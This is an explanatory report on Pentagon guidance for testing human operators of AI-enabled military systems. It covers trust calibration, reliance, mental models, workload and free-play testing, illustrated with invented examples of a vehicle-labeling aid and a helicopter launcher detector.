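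The item on confidence is the weakest of the eight. It calls for evaluating "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", including whether the user can interpret the system's decisions, but confidence can exist without being justified. A crew that accepts nearly every label, right or wrong, is very confident in the recognizer but catches almost none of its errors. A questionnaire about trust wouldn't reveal this. As with the interceptor's vetoes, testers would need separate rates, here for how often the crew accepts correct labels and how often it accepts incorrect ones.

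Pentagon guidance for developmental testing is better on this point. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems refers to "calibrated trust". *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) presents that guidebook for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon. The paper gives three components of a trustworthy model, one of which is that the people working with the model will dependably use it correctly. Testers can observe that directly, regardless of how the crew feels about the model.

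The manual's next requirement, probably its most useful, is that testers evaluate whether users can recognize unexpected behavior and react in time to prevent unintended outcomes. This could have caught the school-bus problem, but only if the software made such a mistake during the test. If the recognizer gets one label in 200 wrong, a trial with 50 labels has about a 78 percent chance (0.995^50) of containing no wrong label, so most crews would never face the situation that the test should examine.

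So testers have to cause failures deliberately. They could freeze the boxes while the vehicles drive on, or make the recognizer stop marking one type of vehicle. They would then record when the gunner notices, what the gunner does, and whether that prevents a wrong shot. Noticing and reacting need separate scores because they call for different fixes. The program should move the switch that turns the boxes off if gunners see that the boxes have frozen but can't find it, and improve the warning or the training if they never notice. Missing boxes are probably harder to notice than frozen ones because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

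### Instructions and teaming

The manual also covers the instructions and resources that users get for operating, maintaining and supporting the system. Testers could give crews only the handbook and the standard course, then count how often the crews need the contractor's help. They could also compare the handbook with the model card, a short document on a model's capabilities and limits that the test strategy must include. If the card shows that recall drops from 90 percent to 60 percent beyond two kilometers, the gunner should know that. The manual doesn't require programs to pass this information to crews.

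The last item is the "operational effectiveness and suitability of human-machine teaming". This is circular because testers are supposed to judge effectiveness partly by judging the effectiveness of teaming. The manual also doesn't define teaming. Whether or not a recognizer that only draws boxes counts as a teammate, the most important data are the results of whole missions: how many enemy and friendly vehicles the crew hit, how long it took, and whether the crew's own vehicle survived.

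### What goes into the teaming evaluation strategy

Every test strategy for an AI-enabled or autonomous system must "include the human-machine teaming evaluation strategy". The manual gives no further instructions, but Manual 5000.100 adds some detail. For each test event, planners must describe any operators or users present, the number of runs or how they will decide it, the variables and the sample size. Where appropriate, they must add statistical measures such as power (the chance of detecting a real effect) and confidence. They must also list the operators they need, the size and type of units, and the training that operators will get.

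A good strategy for the recognizer might use twelve crews from two battalions, all of whom had just finished the standard course. Each crew would drive four routes, two with the recognizer and two without, half of them at night. Testers would insert one failure per crew and measure mission results, workload, and how long the gunner took to notice the failure. A strategy that only surveyed crews after the test would arguably meet the AI manual's requirement too, but a reviewer who wanted more could point to the details that Manual 5000.100 requires.

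Testing only twelve crews leaves a lot of uncertainty. Instruction 5000.98 defines scientific rigor as including "a predetermined level of confidence" but doesn't set the level. Suppose testers choose 95 percent. If eight crews each face one inserted failure and all eight notice it, testers can be 95 percent confident only that at least 69 percent of all such crews would notice. To raise that 69 percent to 95 percent, they would need to test 59 crews and have every one notice. Few programs could borrow that many, so planners should decide beforehand how much uncertainty they can accept.

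The strategy must also identify measures that testers will repeat after fielding as the system and the threat change. Planners can include operator measures among them, which would help with the retesting gap in Directive 3000.09, where software can pass its tests even though the crew's habits no longer fit it. But the manual's examples of change are new sensors, new data, new data feeds and a changing threat, and it doesn't mention new crews, although a vehicle's crew may change more often than its sensors.

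### Cognitive and physiological measurements

The manual calls for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators", again without naming methods. For the recognizer, eye tracking might be the best physiological measure. If gunners spend 40 percent of their time looking outside the boxes on the first day and 5 percent on the third, they have nearly stopped searching on their own, and they may not know it. For a cognitive measure, testers could have the gunner answer routine radio calls and measure how much the answers slow as the number of boxes rises.

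Physiological data can be hard to interpret. A gunner's heart rate may go up because the display is demanding, or because the vehicle has just driven through a ditch. To tell the difference, testers would need runs over the same ground without the recognizer. These measurements also don't show whether the gunner made the right decision, so they can only supplement the mission results.

DOT&E's annual report, unlike the AI manual, describes surveys as often the only means of evaluating usability, workload, fatigue and frustration. That is plausible for frustration, but the manual is right that testers can measure some of the others directly. Surveys do have the advantage that any test team can afford them. The manual's stated purpose for the cognitive and physiological assessments is to inform system development, but developers have settled most of the design by the final operational test.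 Testers would need to use the eye tracker in earlier tests for its results to serve that purpose.

### Simulating rare and dangerous conditions

Some situations are too rare or too dangerous to create on a range, such as a crew firing live ammunition while the recognizer labels a real ambulance as an enemy vehicle. The test strategy must therefore explain how simulation will support tests of human-machine teaming and of "infrequent and dangerous conditions". Testers must combine live systems with simulated ones to explore failures and degraded states safely.

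Instruction 5000.98 distinguishes three kinds of environment. In a live one, real people operate real systems. In a virtual one, real people operate simulated systems, as when a gunner sits in a mock turret. In a constructive one, both the people and the systems are simulated. Testers can use the mock turret to learn how crews react to the mislabeled ambulance. They can't learn this from a constructive simulation, however many times they run it, because the programmer decides how often the simulated gunner notices the error.

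The manual requires testers to check that a simulation is realistic enough for its purpose, with a focus on how faithfully it represents the system's performance and the environment. It also calls for human systems integration planning where appropriate, but it doesn't require testers to check whether crews behave in the simulator as they do in the field. Crews might behave differently, because a gunner in a mock turret isn't cold, tired or afraid, and knows that no one will die. Testers could run a few harmless failures in both settings and compare the results. If crews notice frozen boxes after ten seconds in the simulator but after thirty on the range, the simulator results for the ambulance are probably too optimistic too.

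### What the manual leaves open

The manual sets no passing score for any of the eight items. It doesn't specify how many operators should take part or require a comparison with crews who lack the AI. Without that comparison, testers can miss that the AI doesn't help. If crews with the recognizer find 48 of 60 enemy vehicles, 80 percent may look good even though crews with ordinary sights find 50. Manual 5000.100 does require the test strategy to compare the system with any related older one, but only as part of describing the new system's capabilities.

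Test agencies must also define criteria for whether their testing is adequate. The manual's two examples are how much the test data differ from the training data and how well combinations of features in the data match the operational environment. Both concern datasets, so a program could do well on them with only two crews. Agencies could easily write similar criteria for operators, such as how closely the crews match the eventual users in experience, and whether the test includes combinations like a new gunner at night after twelve hours on duty. The manual's examples aren't exhaustive, so agencies are free to add such criteria.

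DOT&E could reply that one manual for every kind of system has to leave such choices to the program, which is a good defense of the missing scores and numbers. A gunner may have three seconds to check a label, while an intelligence analyst may have an afternoon, so no single limit on response time would suit both. The right number of crews depends on how much crews differ and how small an effect the test needs to detect. If the manual suggested ten crews, many programs would probably use ten whether or not that was enough.

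But the manual is much more specific about data, and it applies the same data rules to every system. It distinguishes four datasets: one for training the model, one for tuning it, one that developers and testers share, and one that testers keep from the developers. The last must not overlap with the others. These rules don't dictate how many images a program needs. DOT&E could have written equally general rules about people. It could have required testers to use crews who haven't rehearsed the test scenarios, to report the crew's results separately from the model's, and to include a comparison without the AI or explain why there isn't one. These rules would work for both the analyst and the gunner. The need for flexibility also doesn't explain the unusual definition of workload.

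### The companion guidebook

DOT&E planned to address many practical choices in guidebooks. According to Jordan and Sparrow, instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks explain how. In its question-and-answer document, *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, DOT&E promised that the guidebooks would provide "clear practice expectations" and that it could update them as technology changes.

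As of March 2026, DOT&E still described the guidebooks as under development. Its *Guidance Archive* had listed a companion guide on testing autonomy as unfinished in December 2025. No DOT&E guidebook on AI seems to have been published since then. The office may have shared one internally, since it keeps some guidance on a restricted site. POGO also found that links to other DOT&E documents had disappeared, which is another reason for caution.

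The delay matters because DOT&E decided to phase in the more ambitious parts of the new policy as guidebooks and examples become available, starting with the parts that are easiest to carry out and bring the most benefit. It hasn't specified which group the operator measures belong to. The new rules also apply only to new programs and to programs that update their test strategies, so an older program may continue for a while without a teaming evaluation strategy.

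In the meantime, testers can use a September 2019 DOT&E memorandum on testing human-system interaction. It replaced four earlier memos on surveys, and the Test and Evaluation Enterprise's *T&E Memoranda* still listed it in July 2025, after the AI manual came out. The developmental guidebook that Jordan and Sparrow present also covers human-machine teaming. Its sponsors plan a second edition with material on generative AI and reinforcement learning. The CDAO's framework on human systems integration directly addresses how AI works with its users.

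## What an operator must understand, according to the Pentagon's AI office

DOT&E's manual tells testers to evaluate whether users can predict and interpret what an AI system does, but it doesn't define either ability. The CDAO had already gone into more detail in its advisory HSI framework of April 2024, which separates several things that an operator can fail to understand and recommends a way to test each one.

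### Thirteen concepts in a decision loop

The HSI framework is one of four that the CDAO published for testers, and the same fault can show up in all four kinds of test. Suppose a helicopter's software scans video of the ground and warns the crew about missile launchers, but often misses launchers in forest. A model test could show poor results on forest images. An integration test might show that vibration blurs the video and makes the problem worse. An operational test would show how many helicopters survive simulated attacks, and the HSI test would show whether crews know not to rely on the software over forest.

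The CDAO built its HSI framework on the observe-orient-decide-act loop, the Air Force officer John Boyd's description of how people make decisions in combat. Seven of its thirteen concepts concern observing and orienting, three concern deciding, and three concern acting. For each concept, the table gives the commitment a test strategy should make, as summarized in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

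| Phase | Concept | What the test strategy should commit to |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and orient | Mental models | Find out what operators believe about the system and how well those beliefs let them predict its behavior |
| Observe and orient | Boundary awareness | Evaluate what operators know about the system's limits |
| Observe and orient | Situational awareness | Measure awareness of the surroundings with more than self-ratings, but promise this only if the program will pay for it |
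| Observe and orient | Information quality: objectivity | Compare the accuracy and uncertainty of the information with what operators need, across operational conditions |
| Observe and orient | Information quality: utility | Test in both developmental and operational testing whether the information helps operators complete their tasks |
| Observe and orient | Information quality: interpretability | Measure in operational testing whether operators can understand the information during realistic spikes in workload |
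| Observe and orient | Explainable AI | State which definition the test uses, and measure how explanations affect mission performance and operators' decisions |
| Decide | Trust and reliance | Measure trust across operational conditions and check whether it matches the system's performance |
| Decide | Emergence | Pay for free-play tests in which people and machines can produce unexpected behavior, and follow up on it |
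| Decide | Workload | Measure workload in normal conditions and, within safety limits, abnormal ones |
| Act | Function allocation | Require the program to submit its division of tasks for evaluation |
| Act | Usability | Evaluate individual subsystems in developmental testing and the whole system of systems in operational testing |
| Act | Training quality | Assess training on representative operators, not engineers, contractors or "golden" crews |

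The concepts fit the loop loosely. Training quality comes under "act", for example, but training also determines much of what operators believe about the system while observing. The loop is probably most useful after a failed trial, when testers want to know whether the crew missed the launcher, misjudged the warning or couldn't work the controls in time.

### Predicting the system, knowing its limits and noticing the threat

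An operator's mental model is what the operator believes about how the system works. Boundary awareness is knowing where the system fails, and situational awareness is knowing what is happening now. The operator who accepted the school-bus label had a faulty mental model of the classifier, thinking it could return "I don't know".

The helicopter detector shows how the three can differ. Suppose it recognizes launchers by their outlines. Testers have 20 recorded scenes, ten of open ground and ten of forest, each with one launcher. The detector gives a warning in nine of the open-ground scenes but only three of the forest scenes. Testers show pilots each scene without the detector's output and ask whether the detector will give a warning.

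A pilot who thinks the detector works everywhere predicts a warning for all 20 launchers and is right 12 times. A pilot who has read that it is unreliable over forest predicts warnings on open ground and none over forest, and is right 16 times. A pilot who also knows that it detects launchers by their outlines might get all 20 right, by predicting warnings for the three forest launchers that stand in clearings and none for the one on open ground under a camouflage net.

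Both of the better-informed pilots have boundary awareness, but the one who knows about outlines has a much better mental model. If the helicopter flies somewhere the instructions don't mention, such as a town, that pilot can guess that the detector will miss a launcher half hidden behind a wall, while the other has only a rule about trees to go on.

Neither kind of knowledge guarantees situational awareness. A pilot who knows all about the forest problem may not notice at dusk that he is now flying over trees instead of fields. Another pilot might misunderstand the detector but still have excellent situational awareness, because he ignores the screen and looks out of the window.

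Boundary awareness also changes what a pilot should conclude when the detector gives no warning. Suppose one area in ten contains a launcher and the detector never gives a false warning. On open ground, where it finds 90 percent of launchers, the absence of a warning lowers the chance that one is present from 10 percent to about 1 percent. Over forest, where it finds 30 percent, the chance falls only to about 7 percent. A pilot who doesn't know that the detector misses more launchers over forest will treat a forested area as nearly safe when the risk has fallen by less than a third.

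Each of these gaps needs a different remedy. Better training could correct a pilot's mental model, and a note on the display could remind the crew of a known limit. If pilots know the limits but don't notice the forest, the program may have to give them less to do or show the terrain on the display.

### When the limits are hard to describe

A pilot can remember a limit like "it fails over forest," but the Department of Defense's AI guidebook warns that machine-learning models often don't have such clear limits. Many physical systems do, such as an aircraft with a set range of altitudes. Human factors research has found a similar limit for two-way voice communication, which gets much worse as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. In a machine-learning model, small changes in the input can produce large changes in the output, so failures can be scattered across the whole range of conditions,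 and in most cases no theory predicts where they will occur.

A real detector might therefore work over most forest but fail over some plowed fields, or when low sun casts striped shadows on the forest. Testers can't check whether pilots know the detector's limits until someone has found those limits. The guidebook suggests deliberately searching for inputs that make the model fail, because a conventional test plan can miss failures that lie between its test points.

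Such a search might find hundreds of failures, far more than a crew could memorize. A short rule like "Don't rely on the detector over trees" is less accurate than a full list, since the detector sometimes works there, but a pilot can use the rule in flight. Testers could give the short rule to some crews and a longer, more precise one to others, and see which crews survive more simulated attacks.

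According to the guidebook, a model's performance changes every time developers retrain it on new data, and they generally can't predict by how much. If a new version finds launchers well in forest but misses them on snow, pilots who learned the old version's limits will wrongly distrust it over forest and rely on it over snow. Testers would then have to check again whether pilots know the model's limits.

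Software can relieve operators of some of this work. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks whether the machine-learning model is dependable for the current input and, if not, switches to a simpler, more dependable one. A similar monitor on the helicopter could show a caution symbol over forest. Pilots would no longer have to remember the limit, but they might take a missing symbol as proof that the detector was working. Testers would therefore need to measure how reliably the monitor shows the symbol and ask pilots what they think its absence means.

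### Information quality

The CDAO divides information quality into objectivity, utility and interpretability. Objectivity is how accurate and certain the information is, relative to what operators need. If the detector marks 100 warnings as 80 percent certain and only 60 turn out to be launchers, the percentage misleads pilots. A 50-meter error in a launcher's position might not matter to a crew trying to fly around it, but it would matter to one trying to shoot at it.

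The information has utility if it helps people do their jobs. The AI guidebook describes a hypothetical detector of chemical agents whose developers have an incentive to make it catch every attack. They penalize missed attacks so heavily in training that it raises many false alarms, perhaps so many that nobody can use it on a real mission, even if its detection rate is excellent.

Interpretability is whether operators can understand the information when they are busy. A line of text with a bearing, a distance and a confidence score may be clear at a desk, but it is harder to read when a pilot is avoiding a power line and listening to two people on the radio. This is a good reason to test interpretability during spikes in workload. These qualities can also conflict. A confidence score on every warning gives pilots more information about the uncertainty, but it takes time to read.

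### Explanations that may not explain much

The CDAO considers an AI system explainable if it gives the causal reasons for its output in terms operators can understand. A good explanation should help operators judge whether the system will keep performing consistently. Because others define explainability differently, the test strategy has to state which definition it uses.

Developers have several techniques for producing explanations. A saliency map shows which parts of an input most affect the output. Another technique, Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME), makes many slightly altered versions of an input, for instance by removing parts of an image, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, and the slopes indicate which parts mattered for inputs close to the original.

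Either technique could highlight a launcher in the helicopter's video. The highlight would show which part of the image mattered but not what the detector responded to there, so the pilot might conclude that the detector had recognized the launcher properly when it hadn't. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that might stop whenever it perceives a certain shade of red, regardless of shape. If a map highlighted an entire stop sign, it would look reassuring even though the vehicle had stopped only because of the color.

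The CDAO is therefore right to recommend measuring how explanations affect decisions. Testers could give highlighted images to half of the pilots and plain warnings to the rest. If pilots with highlights reject more of the false warnings and still accept the real ones, the explanations help. If they accept more warnings of both kinds, the highlights have made them more confident without improving their judgment.

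### Dividing the work between person and machine

Function allocation is the division of tasks between people and machines. The CDAO wants programs to submit it as part of an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is trustworthy enough for its intended use.

The AI guidebook gives the example of a person and an AI-managed sensor who watch a large area together. Both could watch the whole area, or they could split it, and the split could be fixed or change during the mission. If it changes, someone or something has to decide when. Unlike a chart that assigns "surveillance" to both of them, a test could show whether they end up watching the same road and leaving a hill unwatched.

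An allocation can also give a person an impossible job, such as a veto over a missile interceptor with too little time to use it. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook adds that the person may blindly trust such a system or refuse to trust it. The same problems can arise when a person must watch an automated system and step in if it goes wrong. The AI guidebook calls for measuring whether information reaches that person in time, and whether they still monitor the system effectively under heavy workload, fatigue and boredom. A twenty-minute trial is probably too short to test the effects of boredom, so testers might need a four-hour flight with a single failure in the third hour.

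The CDAO uses "usability" to mean both usefulness and ease of use. Usability matters even for a system that acts on its own, because people have to give it orders, get information from it and sometimes stop it. Testers also need to check whether the system's actions match what the operator intended. They test usability at two levels, the component and the whole system, because some problems appear only when components are used together. For example, a detector's warning tone may be clear in a laboratory, but if a cockpit's fuel alarm sounds almost the same, pilots will confuse the two, and only a test of the whole cockpit will show it.

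Training quality affects all the other results. If pilots fail the 20-scene test, the detector may be hard to understand, or the course may have left out the forest problem. Testers could give the test before and after the course. If scores barely rise, the course needs work. If they rise and then fall within three months, pilots need refreshers. The CDAO also recommends continuing training after fielding and updating it as the system's behavior changes.

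### Why one kind of data isn't enough

For each of the thirteen concepts, the CDAO lists the best available measurements, which are a mix of behavioral tests and benchmarks, surveys, and user interviews. These work best together if testers record all three for the same people and connect the results to what happened on the mission.

Suppose twelve helicopter crews can fly straight over a forest or take a longer route around it. Six crews take the longer route, and six say in a survey that the detector is unreliable over trees. If the same six crews did both, knowing the limit may have changed their route. But if the six that went around were the other crews, every crew that knew about the problem flew over the forest anyway. The totals are the same either way, so testers need to have linked each crew's survey answers to its route to tell which happened.

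Interviews could still change the interpretation. They might reveal that the crews that went around the forest were worried about power lines and never thought about the detector. Mission results would show whether the detour was worth it, since a crew that avoids every launcher but arrives too late to pick up the wounded hasn't succeeded.

The AI guidebook argues that testers must find out whether a team made its decisions for valid reasons as well as whether it succeeded, because tests cover too few conditions for a good outcome to show much about how the team will do elsewhere. For example, a crew that avoids a launcher because of nearby power lines might fly straight over another launcher that has none around it.

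Situational awareness is the clearest case where a survey can't replace a behavioral test. A pilot who hasn't seen a launcher doesn't know she missed it, so she may sincerely rate her awareness as six on a scale of one to seven. Another pilot who has seen the launcher, and now worries about what else might be out there, could rate hers as four. The ratings may be useful as a measure of how aware the pilots feel, but here the less aware pilot gives herself the higher rating.

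In a simulator, testers can instead freeze the flight, blank the screens and ask the crew where the nearest threat is and what terrain lies below, then compare the answers with the simulator's record. In a real helicopter flight, which they can't pause, they can place a mock launcher beside the route and see whether the crew reports it.

These methods require more resources than a questionnaire, so the CDAO advises programs not to commit to objective measures of situational awareness unless they will provide adequate resources. This is partly sensible, because an unfunded promise in a test strategy may lead officials to think someone is checking. But it also lets a program with a tight budget avoid measuring awareness entirely, even for a system whose crews depend on it. It would be better to require such programs to state openly that they haven't measured it.

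Even a well-funded program will find some measures missing. The CDAO acknowledges that no "off-the-shelf" measurements exist for explainable AI and emergence, and it notes that several other cases still need new survey scales. Programs can write their own, but then they have to show that the questions measure what they are supposed to. Two programs that each invent a scale for explanations won't be able to compare their scores, and a program office could, deliberately or not, choose questions that make its own system look good.

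### What the developmental guidebooks add

The AI guidebook repeats all thirteen concepts in slightly different wording, so the CDAO's ideas reach testers while a system's design can still change. It recommends evaluating the human factors of a system's planned use very early, often before anyone has chosen a machine-learning design. If the plan for the helicopter requires a pilot to check 30 warnings a minute, testers can use a mock screen and invented warnings to find out that it won't work.

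The Department of Defense's AI guidebook proposes measures for human-machine teams as well as for their individual members. These measures cover what each member knows about the situation, how control passes between human and machine, and whether both have the resources they need. One such resource is attention, which the guidebook says teams must direct to the most important tasks. Testers would need instruments to record where it goes. The guidebook says that measures of team interaction are still incomplete, and that researchers have hardly studied how resources affect a team's success.

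The guidebook also says that a program office's contract may have to include instruments for measuring operators and specify that the government will supply typical users. Safety officials must approve before service members can take part in operational tests. According to the guidebook, these officials will likely want evidence that the service members completely understand how they are supposed to use the system and can promptly stop unwanted behavior. A program could therefore have a strong reason to test understanding early, since a failure might delay its operational test.

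The guidebook considers a requirement such as "detects targets as well as humans" hard to test, because it could refer to the best person or the average one, and to peak or typical performance. This is a fair objection to comparing a machine with "humans" in general, but it applies less to comparing the same crews with and without the detector.

The autonomy guidebook is narrower. It covers only systems that act physically in the world, so it excludes decision aids that don't, such as the school-bus classifier and a helicopter detector that only gives warnings. What it mainly adds about operators is that their involvement can change. A system may need a person to approve its recommendations, let a person watch and intervene when necessary, or run with no oversight at all, and one system can operate in all three ways during a single mission.

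Testers therefore have to examine the transitions. Suppose a drone searches by itself for forty minutes, finds something it can't classify and returns control to an operator who has been busy with two other drones. The operator may need half a minute just to work out where the drone is and what it has been doing. Testing the drone and the operator separately would miss that delay. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook also calls for testing what happens when the system relies on a person to intervene and nobody does. For the drone, testers would tell the operator to ignore the request and see whether the drone circles, flies home or carries on.

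The guidebook also extends the need to understand a system beyond operators to maintainers, commanders, teammates and allies, each of whom needs enough information to do a particular job. A commander may need to know where the drone is allowed to go, while a mechanic needs to know why it didn't take off. Like the CDAO, the guidebook treats questionnaires as insufficient for evaluating teaming. It also acknowledges that the Pentagon's models and measures for teaming "are not yet comprehensive or mature".

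### Later guidance and a proposed standard

When the CDAO announced its frameworks in May 2024, it called them a first step and promised guidebooks, codebooks and in-depth analyses of specialized subjects. It is unclear whether any of these have appeared. The CDAO's page of testing resources offers the 2024 frameworks and a program called the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, whose products help test models but don't fill the gaps in measuring operators. For now, the AI guidebook, which comes from a different Pentagon office, seems to be the most substantial public document to build on the HSI framework.

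Some of the missing methods could come from outside the Pentagon. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), which develops American national standards, wants to create a standard for testing people and AI together. According to HFES's *Proposed Standard* (2025), a working group began in October 2024 and had 12 participants from the Defense Department, industry, universities and other countries. The group was preparing an outline with sections on scenarios, testbeds, methods and metrics.

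The standard would cover whether people can work successfully with an AI system, detect its errors and react appropriately, much as the CDAO's framework and DOT&E's manual do. It would also cover unintended changes in human performance when AI is present. For example, pilots might become worse at finding launchers themselves after a year of flying with the detector. Testers could check for this by switching the detector off for part of a flight and comparing those pilots with others who have never used it.

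HFES plans to cover testing from early development until after deployment, using an existing scale of human readiness levels. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes this scale, which runs from 1 to 9 and rates a system's maturity in terms of HSI. A detector could have excellent software and still rate low if no pilot had tried it.

HFES asked organizations and individuals interested in the standard to sign up for consultation by September 4, 2025, and then closed the form. In June 2026, it still presented the standard as a proposal.

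## Testing trust, reliance and workload with typical crews

Operators who understand an AI system can still use it badly. A helicopter pilot may know that a detector misses launchers over forest but follow it there anyway because he is tired and has a radio call to answer, or he may ignore it out of habit over open ground, where he knows it works well. The CDAO's HSI framework therefore treats trust and reliance separately from mental models and boundary awareness, and calls for tests of whether operators' trust matches the system's performance.

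### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of trust: the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behavior, namely how much the operator uses the system. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and doesn't depend on whether anyone trusts it.

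Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, note that people may rely on a system they don't trust much because they are bored or because the task is too strenuous to do alone. An operator can also trust a system completely and still check every answer because the unit's rules require it. So testers can't infer trust from behavior alone. The reason a crew relies on a system also affects what the program should fix. If a crew accepts every label because it has only three seconds per vehicle, training on the system's weaknesses won't change much.

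Human factors researchers call over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI, also lists "abuse", which means imposing automation without regard to the people it affects. Abuse is the fault of whoever introduced the system, so training operators is unlikely to fix it.

### Two crews with the same aid

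In this invented example, an aid labels each of 1,000 vehicles as military or not military, and 900 of the labels are correct. A crew sees each label and either accepts or overrules it. Since there are only two possible labels, overruling a wrong one always gives the right one.

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 855 of 900 (95%) | 882 of 900 (98%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 70 of 100 (70%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
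| Wrong answers corrected | 30 | 60 |
| All answers accepted | 925 | 922 |
| Vehicles right in the end | 885 | 942 |

The aid alone is right about 900 of 1,000 vehicles. Crew A corrects 30 of the aid's errors but overrules 45 of its right answers, which lowers the total to 885. Crew B corrects 60 errors and overrules only 18 right answers, which raises the total to 942. A report on the software alone would be identical for both crews, because the algorithm's accuracy is 90 percent in each case.

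The two crews also accept almost the same total number of answers, at rates of 92.5 and 92.2 percent. A tester who looked only at these rates might compare them with the aid's 90 percent accuracy and conclude that both crews relied on it about as much as they should. The difference between the crews shows only when accepted answers are counted separately for right and wrong answers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends separate counts for tests of AI users generally.

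A crew improves on the aid's accuracy only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. This aid gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so for each 1 percent of right answers a crew overrules, it must catch more than 9 percent of the wrong ones. Crew A overrules 5 percent of the right answers, so it would have to catch more than 45 percent of the wrong ones, but it catches 30 percent. Crew B overrules 2 percent, so it needs to catch more than 18 percent, and it catches 60 percent.

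A better aid makes this harder. Suppose an update raises the aid's accuracy to 99 percent and Crew B keeps its old habits. It now accepts about 970 of the 990 right answers and corrects 6 of the 10 wrong ones, so it gets 976 vehicles right. That is 14 fewer than the aid would get alone, whereas before the update the same habits added 42. Crew B is no less skilled, but it overrules the aid too often given the aid's new accuracy.

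### Why the CDAO asks for calibration

A program office may want operators to trust its system more, especially if they leave it switched off, but complete trust would help only one of these two crews. If both accepted every answer from the aid, each would be right about 900 vehicles, so Crew A would gain 15 and Crew B would lose 42. Neither crew would be exercising the human judgment that the weapon program promises.

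The CDAO asks for calibrated trust because people who trust an AI more tend to accept more of its wrong answers as well as its right ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations from an AI led people to accept more of its recommendations, whether they were right or wrong. The human-AI team was no more accurate than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. A trust survey might well have made the explanations look like a success.

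Testers can't judge calibration without knowing how the system performs in each condition. Suppose 800 of the vehicles appear by day and the invented aid gets 760 right (95 percent), while 200 appear at night and it gets 140 right (70 percent). Its overall accuracy is still 90 percent. A third crew accepts 92 percent of its answers, both by day and at night. That rate looks reasonable on average, but at night the crew accepts 184 answers, of which at most 140 can be right, so it accepts at least 44 of the 60 wrong ones.

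Testers need to break down the algorithm's results and the crew's by the same conditions, such as time of day. If the program had never tested the aid at night, nobody could tell whether a crew was right to distrust it after dark.

Calibration doesn't mean that the acceptance rate should equal the accuracy, though. If a crew accepted a random 70 percent of the night answers, it would keep 98 of the right ones and correct 18 of the wrong ones, ending with 116 right out of 200. Accepting every answer would give 140. To do better than 140, the crew needs other evidence, such as a thermal camera or a second look from another angle. A well-calibrated crew would check more answers at night and overrule only those where the check gave it a reason. Testers should therefore record when crews check an answer as well as what they decide.

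Test conditions can also affect results in ways that testers wouldn't guess. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, simulated a ground vehicle crossing a minefield while a drone scanned the road ahead. Either a human or an AI classified each road as clear or not clear, and either could choose the route. The AI was faster, but its performance varied more between terrains. With technical performance held constant, changing how the two shared the work changed the results significantly. The human could, for instance, approve the AI's classifications, veto its routes or delegate decisions to it. The relative performance of some arrangements also changed a lot when Singh and Szajnfarber enlarged the map but kept the density of mines the same.

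In the simulation, the performance of a human and an AI working together didn't always fall between that of the human alone and the AI alone, and Crew A shows how that can happen. No real people took part, however. In one arrangement, the simulated human required less confidence from the AI after each correct decision and 20 percent more after the vehicle hit a mine. That rule is plausible, but the modelers chose it, so the simulation can't show how quickly real soldiers lose or regain trust. It could still help testers choose which arrangements to try with real crews.

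### Letting crews leave the system switched off

According to the CDAO's framework, reliance is hard to measure because most test plans require crews to use the system. Testers then can't observe whether the crews would choose to use it. The requirement makes some sense, since program managers who have paid for range time want data on their equipment. But ten crews might all do well with an aid under orders, and six months after fielding, four of them might leave it off because it beeps too much, so only six crews would get the benefit shown in the test.

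Testers could fix this by letting crews choose when to use the aid in some of the runs. They would record when each crew turned it on or off and what had just happened. A log of the switch is probably better than an observer behind the gunner's seat, because soldiers may keep using a disappointing aid if someone from the program is watching.

When crews choose when to use the aid, however, its effect is hard to measure. Suppose a crew judges 70 easy vehicles by eye and gets 68 right. It uses the aid only for the 30 it can't make out, and gets 20 right. The crew is right 97 percent of the time without the aid and 67 percent of the time with it, but the aid may have helped a great deal with the hard ones. So the test also needs runs in which testers decide at random whether the crew has the aid, to measure how much it helps when crews use it. The test still needs free-choice runs to show whether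 crews will use it.

### Free play and off-label use

In free play, testers give the crew and an opposing force a mission and some safety limits, and let both sides choose their own tactics. The CDAO recommends free play because people and machines together can produce behavior that nobody designed, which it calls emergence. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems also lists emergent behavior as an area to test during development, so that the people who plan how forces will use the system can learn from it.

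With the invented vehicle aid, a scripted test might send twelve vehicles past the crew in a fixed order. In free play, the opposing drivers might discover that the aid returns "no" when a tarpaulin covers the wheels. The crew might notice this too and start overruling every "no" for a vehicle with a tarpaulin, including farmers' trucks. Neither the aid's designers nor the people who wrote the crew's handbook planned for this, and a test of either side alone wouldn't reveal it.

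But free play is a poor way to estimate how often crews do something, because no two runs are the same. If testers see a crew overrule the aid on farmers' trucks in one run, they don't know whether one crew in ten would do the same or nine in ten. They need to follow up by showing the same covered trucks to several crews in scripted runs.

Crews in free play may also use a system in ways its developers never intended. This is called off-label use, a term borrowed from the practice of prescribing a drug for a condition it isn't approved to treat. A crew might point the vehicle aid at boats, or treat a row of "no" answers as proof that a road is safe for a convoy. The second misuse is harder to spot because the aid is still classifying vehicles. An error rate that is acceptable for counting traffic could be far too high for choosing a convoy's route.

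Testers could ask crews beforehand what else they would like to use the aid for, or leave it with a unit for a week and look through the logs. Some of these uses will be good ideas, and the program can then test them properly. It can train crews to avoid the rest or have the software block them.

### Busy minutes and quiet hours

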